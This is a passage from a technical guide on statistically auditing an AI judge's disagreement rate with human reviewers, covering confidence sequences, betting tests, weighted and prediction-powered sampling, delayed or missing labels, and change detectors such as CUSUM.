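where B is the beta function, available in any statistical software.

With 10 disagreements in 200 labels, the tuned sequence runs from 1.5% to 10.9%. It still includes 10%, but the wealth against that rate is now 7.7 instead of 1.1. If disagreements keep arriving at exactly 5%, the methods exclude a 10% rate after about the following numbers of labels:

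| Method | Labels | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 395 | 20 |
| Mixture tuned to 200 labels | 265 | 13 |
| Fixed clearance bet aimed at 5% | 179 | 9 |

N doesn't have to be precise, but it is safer to guess low. In the normal approximation, a sequence tuned to 200 labels has a half-width of 3.0 standard errors at 200 labels. The half-width is 3.8 standard errors at 20 labels, but only 3.2 at 2,000 and 3.6 at 20,000. The team must choose N before the audit starts.

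### Other constructions

The beta-binomial mixture is a natural choice for a plain disagreement rate. A cost-weighted loss, or a rate that changes during the audit, may need a different construction. The table shows the results of several constructions on the same 200 labels, each tuned for that sample size where possible.

| Construction | What it assumes | Interval for 10 in 200 | Computation |
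|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial mixture | Constant rate | 1.5% to 10.9% | Solve an equation for each end |
| Hoeffding-type | Values between 0 and 1 | 0% to 15.7% | Closed formula |
| Empirical-Bernstein mixture | Values between 0 and 1 | 0% to about 11.5% | Solve an equation |
| Adaptive betting | Values between 0 and 1, constant mean | Depends on the order of the labels | Check a grid of candidates |
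| Asymptotic | Many labels, stable variance | 0.3% to 9.7% | Closed formula |

Hoeffding-type sequences allow for the largest possible variance of values between 0 and 1, which is 0.25. At a 5% disagreement rate, the variance is only 0.0475, so the interval is more than twice as wide as necessary.

Empirical-Bernstein sequences estimate the variance from the data. Before each label, the team predicts its value, for example with the average of the earlier labels. The half-width depends on the sum of the squared prediction errors,

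V = (X₁ − X̂₁)² + … + (Xₙ − X̂ₙ)²

where X̂ᵢ is the prediction for label i. Any prediction based on past information keeps the guarantee, and better ones give narrower intervals. A team could therefore use a case's topic to predict how likely a disagreement is.

Adaptive betting sequences also estimate the variance, but they use it to set the bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's hedged capital version splits the starting money between a bet that the rate is above m and a bet that it is below m. In their simulations, betting gave the narrowest sequences for all four kinds of data tested, from high-variance zeros and ones to values concentrated in a small range. The advantage was clearest when the variance was low and the distribution lopsided, as it is for a judge that seldom disagrees with people. For fair coin flips, the hedged sequence was about as wide as the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein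 ones. Each width was averaged over only five random draws, so small differences mean little.

The comparison included an earlier improvement by Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*. They divided the stream into stretches, applied a sharper inequality to each, and split the error budget among them. Their method needed about half as many samples as the alternatives they tested, both for estimating a mean and for finding the best of several options.

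Computing time depends mainly on the betting rule. For 1,000 labels and 1,000 candidate rates, the hedged sequence took a quarter of a second on a laptop, while a rule that recalculated the best bet from all past data took more than three minutes. At 20 labels a day, either would be fast enough.

Asymptotic sequences rely on the normal approximation, like the textbook interval, so they are guaranteed only in the limit, as the number of labels before the first look grows. In the example, which uses one too early, the asymptotic interval is the only one in the table that excludes 10%, because the formula is symmetric around 5% and does not account for the longer upper tail of a small count. Howard and colleagues tested a formula of this kind in 1,000 simulated streams with a true rate of 1%. It exceeded its allowed error rate, while the beta-binomial and empirical-Bernstein sequences stayed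 within theirs. A good judge also has a low disagreement rate, so a team auditing one should use an asymptotic sequence only after seeing many disagreements as well as many labels.

### What a known last label buys

A team may know that an audit will end at a certain point, for example because the judge will be replaced. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, show how to use this. A confidence horizon covers the true rate at every look between a first label m and a last label Δm, with no guarantee outside that window. In its simplest form, the interval after t labels is

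p̂ ± z × σ̂ / √t

where p̂ is the observed rate, σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of a label, and z depends on Δ and the error budget. If Δ is 1, there is a single look and z is the familiar 1.96. For a window from 200 to 2,000 labels, z is about 2.8.

Another version narrows faster, in proportion to 1/t. It is the continuous counterpart of the O'Brien–Fleming design, just as the simplest form is the counterpart of Pocock's. The table gives approximate half-widths in standard errors:

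| Method | At 200 labels | At 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence tuned to 200 labels, no last label | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Horizon narrowing as 1/√t | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Horizon narrowing as 1/t | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary interval, for one planned look only | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The simplest finite-horizon version narrows the interval by only about a tenth. The faster-narrowing version is almost useless at the start, but by the end its interval is nearly as narrow as one from a single planned look. It would suit a team that must report after 2,000 labels and wants to stop earlier only if the judge is extremely bad. Both versions are asymptotic, so the warning about small counts applies to them too. A judge that stays in service after label 2,000 needs a new audit, because the old one has no error budget left.

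### A constant rate or a running average

So far, p has been a single number. If the disagreement rate changes during the audit, the interval has to refer to something else. The usual choice is the running average

p̄ₙ = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

where pᵢ is the chance of a disagreement on label i, given everything before it. The Hoeffding-type mixture and the empirical-Bernstein mixture of Howard and colleagues cover this average at every look. So do confidence horizons, in large samples, if the variance settles down. The beta-binomial formulas above and the betting sequences need a constant rate.

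One-sided betting tests support weaker conclusions under drift. An alarm at the 5% bar shows that the disagreement rate exceeded 5% for at least one label so far, and a clearance at 10% shows only that the rate was below 10% for at least one label. A judge whose rate has risen from 2% to 12% may therefore pass the clearance test because of its early labels, even though it is unacceptable now. The running average has a similar weakness, since good early labels can keep it low for a long time, as the section on catching a decline explains.

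Whether an alarm counts as false can also depend on which of the two kinds of guarantee is used. The judge in the previous section had a rate that rose from 3% to 7%, but its running average never exceeded 5%. A betting test's alarm after the rise is correct, but the same alarm would be false if the claim were about the running average. The team therefore has to decide which claim it is testing before the audit begins.

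If the disagreement rate is constant, the team can narrow the intervals without collecting more labels by keeping only the rates that lie in every interval so far. This running intersection is valid because, with 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate at the same time. If the rate changes, the intersection can become empty. Suppose the first 500 labels contain 10 disagreements and the next 500 contain 75. The uniform mixture has an upper limit of 5.3% after label 500 and a lower limit of 5.6% after label 1,000, so no rate lies in both intervals.

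An empty intersection of the intervals is a sign that the disagreement rate has changed. Johari and colleagues' testing platform then discards the old data and starts again. Howard and colleagues object that the user suddenly goes from a very precise estimate to almost no information, and that the estimate just before the reset may be misleading. They would report the intervals without intersecting them if the judge's disagreement rate may drift.

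### Comparing the live rate with the launch rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to monitor a model whose acceptable error rate comes from its performance at launch. Applied to a judge with a total false-alarm budget of 5%, the monitor works like this:

1. Before launch, collect a fixed number of human labels and compute an upper bound U on the launch rate, with a 2.5% chance of error. An ordinary bound is enough, because the team computes it only once.
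2. After each live label, compute a lower bound Lₙ on the running average of the live rate. These bounds come from a confidence sequence, with a 2.5% chance that any of them is ever too high.
3. Raise the alarm when Lₙ > U + ε, where ε is the tolerated increase.

Suppose the live average never exceeds the launch rate by more than ε. A false alarm then requires either U to be below the true launch rate or some Lₙ to be above the true live average. Each has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. The team can split the 5% differently between the two. With a fixed bar, it skips the first step, compares Lₙ with the bar and uses the full 5% for the live data.

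Using the baseline delays the alarm. In the earlier example of 50 disagreements in 1,000 launch labels, the alarm threshold is about 8.5%. If the live rate is 15% from the first day, an empirical-Bernstein bound takes about 375 labels, or 19 days, to exceed that threshold. At a live rate of 12%, it takes about 1,000 labels, or 50 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the monitor on simulated data in which the mix of two classes changed after launch. They used 1,000 launch labels, up to 2,000 live labels and a tolerance of five percentage points, and ran each setting 250 times. Tests with variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful changes more often and sooner than tests with Hoeffding bounds, and betting bounds did best. In a second simulation the mix changed every 200 labels, so only the empirical-Bernstein mixture was valid, and it consistently detected the harmful rise in average error.

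They then ran the monitor on image classifiers, using artificially corrupted images as the live data. For handwritten digits, they set the tolerance at ten percentage points and ran each setting 50 times. Uncorrupted images caused no alarm. Of the corruptions tested, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though it looks the mildest to a person. The result held for five separately trained networks. In a second experiment, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set missed the correct one. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently triggered an alarm.

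These experiments support the central claim that the monitor can ignore changes that leave performance intact. They are weaker evidence of how quickly it would detect a failing judge, because the damage was present from the first live image and correct labels were available immediately.

For comparison, Podkopaev and Ramdas tried conformal test martingales, which are betting tests of whether the data come from one unchanging distribution. These reacted similarly to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They could not detect a harmful change that was already present at the start of the live data, because the distribution did not change after that.

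## Choosing which cases people label, and handling late or missing labels

The tests and intervals so far rely on the labelled cases being a fair sample of everything the judge decides, which random sampling ensures. A team can still label some kinds of case more often than others if it knows each case's probability of being chosen and weights the labels accordingly. This saves at most about 14% of the labels in the example below, and favouring doubtful cases too strongly wastes labels. Late and missing labels are more dangerous, because an audit can pass an unacceptable judge if the labels for hard cases arrive last.

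### Uniform random sampling

The simplest design sends each verdict to a reviewer with the same probability, 1% in the running example. The earlier formulas then apply without weights.

Labelling the first 20 cases each morning is not a substitute for random sampling, since morning cases may differ from evening ones. Letting reviewers skip a long case and take the next one also biases the sample against long cases. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study how to choose among customer-service systems using an AI judge and a few human reviews. They advise managers to store the audit probability with every case, because it is needed to correct for uneven sampling later.

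### Labelling mainly doubtful cases

Reviewers' time seems better spent on cases where the judge is unsure. Suppose a tenth of all cases are doubtful and the judge disagrees with people on 20% of them, but on only 3.33% of the rest. The overall disagreement rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.33%, or 5.0%, so the judge is acceptable. The team audits doubtful cases with a probability of 50% and the others with a probability of 5%. Out of 2,000 cases, it can expect these results:

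| | Cases | Labels | Disagreements | Weight | Weighted disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Other | 1,800 | 90 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 2,000 | 190 | 23 | | 100 |

The raw average is 23/190, or about 12%, more than twice the true rate. On these labels, the fixed alarm bet from the section on sequential tests would reach a wealth of about 1,000, fifty times its threshold, even though the judge is acceptable.

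Ao and colleagues prove that when the judge's score influences which cases people review, the plain average of their labels can converge to a wrong value, even with unlimited labels.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the average by counting each label 1/π times, where π is the audit probability of that case. A doubtful case has a 50% audit probability, so its label counts twice. Any other case has a 5% audit probability, so its label counts 20 times. The weighted disagreements in the table add up to 100 out of 2,000 cases, which matches the true rate of 5.0%.

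In general, with R = 1 for a labelled case and R = 0 for an unlabelled one, the estimate after N verdicts is

(R₁X₁/π₁ + … + R_N X_N/π_N) / N

The audit probability may depend on anything known before the label arrives, including the judge's confidence, the topic and all earlier labels, but it must never be zero. If the team audited only doubtful cases, no weighting of the labels could reveal errors among the other 90%, where the judge may be confident but wrong. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum audit rate within every segment, such as each language or type of task, because the overall rate can be adequate even when nobody reviews one of the segments.

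The correction makes the estimate noisier because only three disagreements are expected among the other cases, and each counts as 20. If six turn up by chance, the estimate rises from 5% to 8%.

### Why small audit probabilities force smaller bets

The weights fit easily into the betting tests. For the clearance test, an unlabelled case leaves wealth unchanged, and a labelled case multiplies it by

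1 + (λ/π)(0.10 − X)

This factor averages 1 + λ(0.10 − X) over the random audit draw, the same as if people had labelled every case. The test therefore keeps its guarantee.

The effective bet on a label is λ divided by the audit probability π, so the cases least likely to be audited carry the largest bet. That bet cannot exceed 1.111, or a disagreement would make wealth negative. If the smallest audit probability is 5%, λ can be at most 0.056, which limits the effective bet on a doubtful case to 0.111. If the smallest probability were 0.5%, that limit would fall to 0.011, and a doubtful case's label would barely affect the result.

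In the example, an audit using the best value of λ clears the judge after about 263 labels on average, compared with 179 under uniform sampling. The team spends more than half of its reviewing effort on doubtful cases and waits longer for a verdict. To keep the bets from becoming too small, Gao and colleagues set a minimum audit probability before the audit starts and limit the bets to match it.

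### Prediction-powered estimation

People label only about 1% of cases, but a computer can process all of them. Prediction-powered estimation uses a cheap predictor of disagreement on every case and then corrects the predictor's bias with the human labels. Under uniform sampling it works as follows:

1. For each case, the predictor gives a number f between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that a person would disagree with the judge.
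2. The team averages f over all cases.
3. On the labelled cases, it averages the prediction error, X − f.
4. It adds the two averages.

Suppose the judge gives 20,000 verdicts in ten days, and the predicted chance of disagreement averages 4% across them. People label 200 of these cases and disagree with the judge on 14, or 7%, while the predictions for those 200 average 5%. The predictions were too low by an average of 2 percentage points, so the estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%. The plain average of 7% was too high because the sample contained somewhat harder cases than usual, according to the predictions.

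The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, because the third step subtracts the bias that the second step adds. If some cases are more likely to be audited than others, the team weights each prediction error by 1/π, where π is that case's audit probability. The team can also train the predictor on audit labels, as long as each prediction uses only earlier labels.

The judge's confidence can be used to predict where human labels will disagree with its verdicts, since 70% confidence in a verdict suggests a 30% chance of disagreement. A second model can also serve as the predictor, by flagging the cases where its verdict differs from the judge's. The judge's own verdict can't, because it always agrees with itself and so would predict no disagreement anywhere, leaving the plain average unchanged.

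With many unlabelled cases and well-scaled predictions, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual disagreements. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter, and 0.3 by only 9%. Disagreements with a good judge are rare and often hard to predict, so a team should expect a modest reduction. In the example with doubtful cases, predicting disagreement from a case's group gives a correlation of only 0.23.

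### Prediction-powered monitoring in practice

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds such predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which compares a live error rate with the rate at launch. At each step, the extended monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. It multiplies the predictions by a factor η to control how much the estimate relies on them, and sets η using the previous 60 steps. It then uses an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence to calculate a lower limit on the live error rate.

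In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor that used predictions from a larger model raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the monitor that used only labels. When the predictions came from the classifier's own confidence, and error was measured differently, the monitor with predictions raised the alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about 790.

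The second experiment followed a small language model that answered exam-style questions. From step 200, the stream included harder questions, which a larger model had answered incorrectly. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. Better predictors led to earlier alarms, with the average falling from step 509 for the weakest of five predictors to step 450 for the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

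Each step used one human label, so using predictions saved 30 to 40 labels in the three comparisons, or up to two days in the running example. That is useful but small compared with the 160 to 220 steps the alarm still took after the error rate crossed the limit.

The experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% by default, compared with 5% in the running example. Allowing a lower probability would make both kinds of monitor slower to raise an alarm. The prediction-based estimate for one step can also fall below 0 or above 1, so the method has to allow for a wider range of values. This loosens its limits somewhat, so a team with a nearly useless predictor would do better without it.

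### How uneven the audit probabilities should be

For a given number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each case's audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of its label. If q is the chance of disagreement on a case, given everything known before the audit, that standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). In the example, it is 0.40 for doubtful cases and 0.18 for the others. The best ratio of audit probabilities is therefore about 2.2 to 1, far below the 10 to 1 that the team used.

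The table compares four designs, each with an average audit probability of 1%. The last column shows how many labels each design needs for the same precision, relative to the plain average under uniform sampling.

| Design | Doubtful cases labelled per day | Other cases labelled per day | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, plain average | 2 | 18 | 100% |
| Uniform, with predictions | 2 | 18 | 95% |
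| 2.2 to 1, with predictions | 4 | 16 | 86% |
| 10 to 1, with predictions | 10 or 11 | 9 or 10 | 122% |

The predictions here are the true disagreement rates of the two groups. A real team would have to estimate those rates from labels, so it would save less.

Gao and colleagues' method, adaptive human auditing, learns the predictions and the audit probabilities during the audit. It samples uniformly until it has at least 30 labels. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, then estimates the expected label and its standard deviation for each new case. The method sets the audit probability in proportion to this standard deviation, subject to the minimum, and adjusts the scale to keep the average probability within the labelling budget. It then builds a betting confidence sequence from the weighted and corrected labels.

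On Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences, using the outputs of three cheaper models to predict agreement. With up to 20% of the cases audited, their method needed about 870 labels on average for a 95% confidence sequence with a total width of 0.10. The best competing method, which mixes uncertainty-based with uniform sampling, needed about 1,100. At 20 labels a day, their method would take about 44 days and the competing method about 55. On two other tasks, estimating the political leaning of news articles and the share of misleading headlines, their method needed 15% and 17% fewer labels for the same width.

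Only part of this gain came from choosing better cases. In a simulation, Gao and colleagues kept their estimation method fixed and changed only the audit rule. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing. Auditing the cases where the judges were most uncertain did about as well as uniform auditing, and auditing those where the judges disagreed most with one another did markedly worse. A judge's uncertainty is a poor guide to where labels are informative, because a judge can be uncertain on cases where it reliably agrees with people and confident on cases it gets wrong.

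Adaptive sampling can need more labels than auditing with a fixed probability. In the same simulated setting, one earlier adaptive method needed 1,121 labels to reach a width of 0.10, while uniform auditing with standard prediction-powered estimation needed 880. The two methods differed in more than their sampling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the audit rule.

Ao and colleagues tested a case much like the example here, with two equally common groups of cases, one with five times the variance of the other. Knowing the variances in advance reduced total cost by 21% compared with uniform auditing, while learning them during the audit reduced it by only 8%. The benefit varies with the problem. In a different simulation, their learned rule cut the cost of finding the best of four systems by about half.

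For the running example, uniform sampling with a prediction-based correction is a sensible default. If the judge is acceptable, the first ten days of labels contain only about ten disagreements, too few to learn reliably where other disagreements are likely. A team that already knows which cases are risky could audit them two or three times as often as the rest.

Gao and colleagues' method is also limited by its assumptions that the population of cases does not change and that human labels contain no errors. Its main test had an agreement rate of 62%, which gave the random forest many disagreements to learn from. A judge with 95% agreement gives it much less information per label.

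A team comparing several judges can also get more from each human label by using it to score every judge's verdict on that case. In a November 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues prove that sharing labels this way can lower the cost of finding the best system.

### Labels that arrive late

Many sequential monitors assume immediate labels. For example, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a betting monitor that receives the correct answer right after each decision. Human labels take longer and do not always arrive in the order the team requested them.

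Using labels in the order they come back is valid if the delay is unrelated to the result. That condition is plausible if reviewers work through a single queue in order and the delay depends only on their workload. If the delay depends on the topic but is unrelated to the result within each topic, the team can run a separate test for each topic.

The method fails when labels for easy cases arrive first. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 55% of the 10% of cases that are doubtful, and on 5% of the rest. Its overall disagreement rate is 10%, which is unacceptable. General reviewers return 18 ordinary labels a day, while the day's two doubtful cases go to a specialist who takes three weeks to label them. For those three weeks, the test receives only the ordinary labels, which have a 5% disagreement rate. The clearance bet needs about 179 such labels on average, so it will typically clear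 the judge after ten days.

One remedy is to process labels in the order the team selected the cases, holding each label until all earlier ones have arrived. If labels also don't affect the bets while they are held, the original guarantee applies regardless of delays. However, one slow specialist can delay the processing of all later labels.

Another option is to assume the worst about pending labels. With the fixed bets from the earlier section, the clearance test counts each pending label as a disagreement, and the alarm test counts it as an agreement. Neither test's wealth can then exceed what it would be with complete labels, so both guarantees still hold. However, this makes clearance harder. If 180 labels have returned with eight disagreements, clearance wealth is about 43, and each pending label halves it. The team can still clear the judge with one label pending, but has to wait if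 there are two.

Ao and colleagues build the same worst-case idea into a confidence sequence. With P labels pending after N verdicts and a minimum audit probability of π, they widen the interval on each side by

P / (πN)

In the running example, 20 pending labels after ten days widen the interval by 20/(0.01 × 20,000), or 10 percentage points, making it too wide to be useful. After 100 days, the same backlog adds only one point. This guarantee makes no assumption about the delays, so it holds even if the labels for the hard cases arrive last.

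The experimental evidence is weaker than the proof. Ao and colleagues ran 60 trials in which label delays had a fixed maximum, were typical of a short queue, or were occasionally very long. Their intervals, designed for at least 90% coverage, contained the true values at all times in 95% to 100% of trials, and the median delay to the decision was at most three rounds. However, the task was to distinguish a system with perfect accuracy from one with about 7% accuracy, and the delays came from preset distributions. The trials therefore provide little evidence about close decisions in which the difficult labels arrive late.

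A team may want a provisional figure while labels are pending. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) fills in each pending label with the model's own estimated probabilities. The bias of the result depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, meaning how close the model comes to being right 80% of the time when it states 80%. On real data, the correction recovered recall (the share of true cases that the model detects) in some settings, but only partly corrected other measures. Such a figure may be useful on a dashboard, but an alarm or clearance should not depend on it.

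### Labels that never arrive

Some labels never arrive. A reviewer may leave a case unanswered, or a customer may delete the conversation before anyone reads it. Dropping these cases is harmless only if they have the same disagreement rate as the others, but reviewers probably abandon hard cases more often.

The worst-case rule for pending labels also covers labels that never arrive. Suppose a team samples 200 cases, receives 180 labels and finds nine disagreements. The disagreement rate among the returned labels is 5%, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 4.5% (9/200) to 14.5% (29/200), depending on the 20 missing labels. That range is consistent with both an acceptable and an unacceptable judge.

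Even a few missing labels make clearance much slower under this rule:

| Share of labels missing | Sampled cases to clear a 5% judge | Sampled cases to raise an alarm on a 10% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 179 | 145 |
| 2% | 505 | 156 |
| 5% | More than 80,000 | 175 |

These figures assume that labels go missing at random and that the team adjusts its bets to the gaps. If the clearance test counts missing labels as disagreements, a judge with a 5% disagreement rate and 5% of its labels missing looks almost like one with a 10% rate, so the audit practically never ends. Alarms are affected much less, because counting missing labels as agreements hardly changes a 10% disagreement rate.

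Chasing missing labels therefore helps more than sampling new cases. If the team can't recover all of them, it can follow up a random half and make sure a second reviewer labels every case in that half. Each follow-up label then counts twice, because its overall audit probability is half the original. This replaces the worst-case assumption with ordinary sampling error.

### User complaints as labels

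Complaints require no reviewing effort, but we don't know how likely a user is to complain about a given error, so we can't correct for it by weighting. Users also see only some of the judge's mistakes. Netflix viewers can complain about a misleading note that the judge passed, but they never see a good note that it blocked. Prati and de Faria describe the same problem in lending, where lenders learn only whether the applicants they accepted repay.

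It is better to treat a complaint as a reason to audit a case. Suppose the team waits a week after each verdict, then sends a reviewer every case with a complaint and a random sample of the others. If there are 2,000 verdicts and five complaints a day, and the team can get 20 labels a day, it has 15 labels left for the other 1,995 cases, so each of those labels represents 133 cases. Suppose that over 20 days, reviewers uphold 80 of 100 complaints and disagree with the AI judge on 15 of 300 random cases.

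- The raw average is 95/400, or 24%.
- The weighted estimate is (80 + 15 × 133)/40,000, or 5.2%.

Complaints make up a quarter of the labels but add only 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. They help people find and fix particular errors but are much less useful for measuring how common errors are. An absence of complaints is no evidence that the judge is good. Upheld complaints give a minimum for the number of errors, but it is usually far too low to decide anything. In the running example, it would take more than 100 upheld complaints a day to show from complaints alone that the disagreement rate exceeds 5%.

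### Searching for weak subgroups

When a team wants to know whether the judge fails badly on any kind of case, rather than how often it fails overall, the best approach is to label the kinds of cases where failures seem likely. In the first example, the judge has an acceptable overall failure rate of 5% but a 20% rate on doubtful cases. Sampling only doubtful cases would show that their rate exceeds 10% after about 67 labels on average. Uniform sampling would take about 670, because only one label in ten comes from that group.

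Zhou and colleagues, who searched a clinical-notes system for weak spots (see the section on sequential tests), define two opposing hypotheses for such a search. The first is that the AI system meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup above a certain size. The second is that the search strategy will find a failing subgroup within a set number of labels and then keep sampling from failing subgroups. Rejecting the first shows that a failing subgroup exists, while rejecting the second means the system has passed this particular search.

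Before each label, the searcher picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the judge's accuracy on that subgroup is below the minimum. The choice of subgroup may depend on all earlier labels. If every subgroup meets the minimum, no choice gives the searcher a favourable bet, so Ville's inequality still limits false alarms. In the most successful version, the searcher also divided the stake among many possible starting times, because a search usually needs some labels before it finds a weak subgroup.

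On the clinical notes, the searcher received only numerical summaries of the text, without the categories. It still sampled the least accurate categories most often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the searcher chose it. In simulations where the searcher started with the weak subgroup already identified, 15 to 25 labels could be enough.

Passing a search is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the planned number of labels has been collected, because the search might still find a weak spot. In their simulations, search strategies fixed in advance often missed real weak spots, so the system passed. A pass supports a claim about all subgroups only if the strategy would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists.

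A team cannot estimate the overall disagreement rate from labels collected in a search for failures, because the sample favors failures and nobody knows each case's chance of selection. A team that wants to both find failures and test the overall rate should divide its labels beforehand, for example into 15 random and 5 targeted ones a day, and use only the random ones for the test.

### Monitoring without labels

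Some methods try to do without new human labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the deployed model makes large errors. They use labelled data from before launch to choose a cut-off above which a predicted error is usually a real one. After launch, a monitor raises an alarm if the share of cases above the cut-off rises too far.

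The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the average share of cases the second model wrongly flags does not rise above its level before launch. For a judge, this means the second model must not start flagging more cases on which people would agree with the judge. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this assumption always holds exactly, but they report only small violations in realistic settings.

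They tested the cut-offs on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, by removing some kinds of data from training and gradually bringing them back afterwards. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of their variation. Even so, after the change, usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong, though the share sometimes reached 40%. It caught 40% to 90% of the large errors.

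These results show that a rough predictor can be useful, but checking the assumption requires labels. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection and add that label-free methods often need many cases. In their image experiment, a label-free monitor raised no alarm in the period they studied.

Ao and colleagues prove a more basic limit for choosing among systems. If a judge's bias can differ from one system to another, two situations can produce exactly the same judge scores even though a different system is best in each. Similarly, for a single judge, if people adopt a stricter standard while the cases and the judge stay the same, the disagreement rate rises but every number available to a label-free monitor stays the same. Concluding without labels that a judge is still acceptable would also require assuming that the predictor keeps detecting as many real disagreements as before. A label-free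 alarm is therefore best used as a reason to request more human labels.

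## Catching a decline after a long good record

An alarm test that started at launch reacts slowly to a late decline, because it lost most of its wealth while the judge was good. In the running example, a test that has processed 1,000 labels from a judge with a 5% disagreement rate needs about 950 more labels to detect a jump to 10%, while a new test would need about 145. Change detectors avoid this problem by allowing for a decline that starts at any time, but they will eventually raise false alarms about a judge that never declines.

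### How a good record delays the alarm

With the fixed alarm bet, the logarithm of wealth falls on average by 0.0167 per label at a 5% disagreement rate and rises by 0.0207 at 10%. After 1,000 good labels the logarithm stands at about −16.7, so the original unit has shrunk to about 0.00000006. An alarm at a wealth of 20 requires a logarithm of 3.0. After the jump, the test therefore needs

(3.0 + 16.7) / 0.0207 ≈ 950 labels

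or 48 days. A new test needs only 3.0/0.0207, or about 145 labels, which take seven days.

A better record makes the delay longer. If the judge had disagreed with people on only 2% of the first 1,000 cases, the test would need about 2,040 labels to detect the same 10% rate.

The plug-in bet loses less because it stakes almost nothing while its estimate of the disagreement rate is close to 5%. But after 1,000 good labels that estimate also moves slowly, so the bets stay small for weeks after the jump. With the 20 imaginary labels used earlier, this test needs roughly 600 labels to detect the jump.

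A running average also responds slowly after a long good record. After 1,000 labels at 5% and 500 at 10%, it is only 6.7%. In the earlier example of Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, a lower bound on this average has to exceed about 8.5% for the monitor to raise an alarm. The average itself would take about 2,330 labels at the new rate, or 117 days, to pass 8.5%, and its lower bound would take longer.

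### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors

Nobody knows in advance when a decline will begin, so the gambler can open a new account with 1 unit before every label and keep all the accounts running. One account will then start with its full unit just as the decline begins. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) develops this idea into a general method. An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of labels up to that time, as long as nothing has changed.

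The CUSUM detector follows the richest account. Its name is short for "cumulative sum", and it goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954. (The next section compares a relative, the Page–Hinkley test, with other methods on judge data.) The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up all the accounts. Neither requires the team to store the accounts separately, because each has a simple recursion:

CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

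Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

Both start at M₀ = 0. Lₙ is the factor for the latest label, here 2 for a disagreement and 0.947 for an agreement. Any other betting factor from the earlier sections also works, including those for weighted losses and uneven audit probabilities.

The table applies both recursions to the eight labels from the section on sequential tests.

| Label | Result | Test from launch | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
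|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | agree | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 3 | agree | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.70 |
| 4 | disagree | 1.70 | 2.00 | 7.39 |
| 5 | agree | 1.61 | 1.89 | 7.95 |
| 6 | agree | 1.53 | 1.79 | 8.48 |
| 7 | disagree | 3.05 | 3.59 | 18.96 |
| 8 | agree | 2.89 | 3.40 | 18.91 |

With CUSUM, the gambler never enters a bet with less than 1 unit, so the total after a thousand agreements is 0.95, the same as after one. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is less alarming than it looks by comparison, because the gambler has paid in eight units by then and the threshold for this detector is much higher than 20.

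### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the expected number of labels before a false alarm while nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of labels between a decline and the alarm. Researchers usually report the average delay for the worst possible date of the decline. Gary Lorden's version also uses the least favourable labels before that date, while Moshe Pollak's averages over the sequences of earlier labels that have not yet caused an alarm.

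Shin and colleagues guarantee that raising an alarm when the detector reaches a threshold of c gives an average run length of at least c. The detector's value is at least c when the alarm comes, and its expected value at that moment is at most the expected number of labels by then, so the expected number of labels is at least c. The labels and bets must meet the same conditions as in the sequential tests.

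After a jump to 10%, the account opened at the jump needs about ln(c)/0.0207 labels to reach the threshold:

| Threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 labels (1 day) | 145 labels (7 days) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 labels (50 days) | 335 labels (17 days) |
| 7,300 | 7,300 labels (1 year) | 430 labels (22 days) |
| 73,000 | 73,000 labels (10 years) | 540 labels (27 days) |

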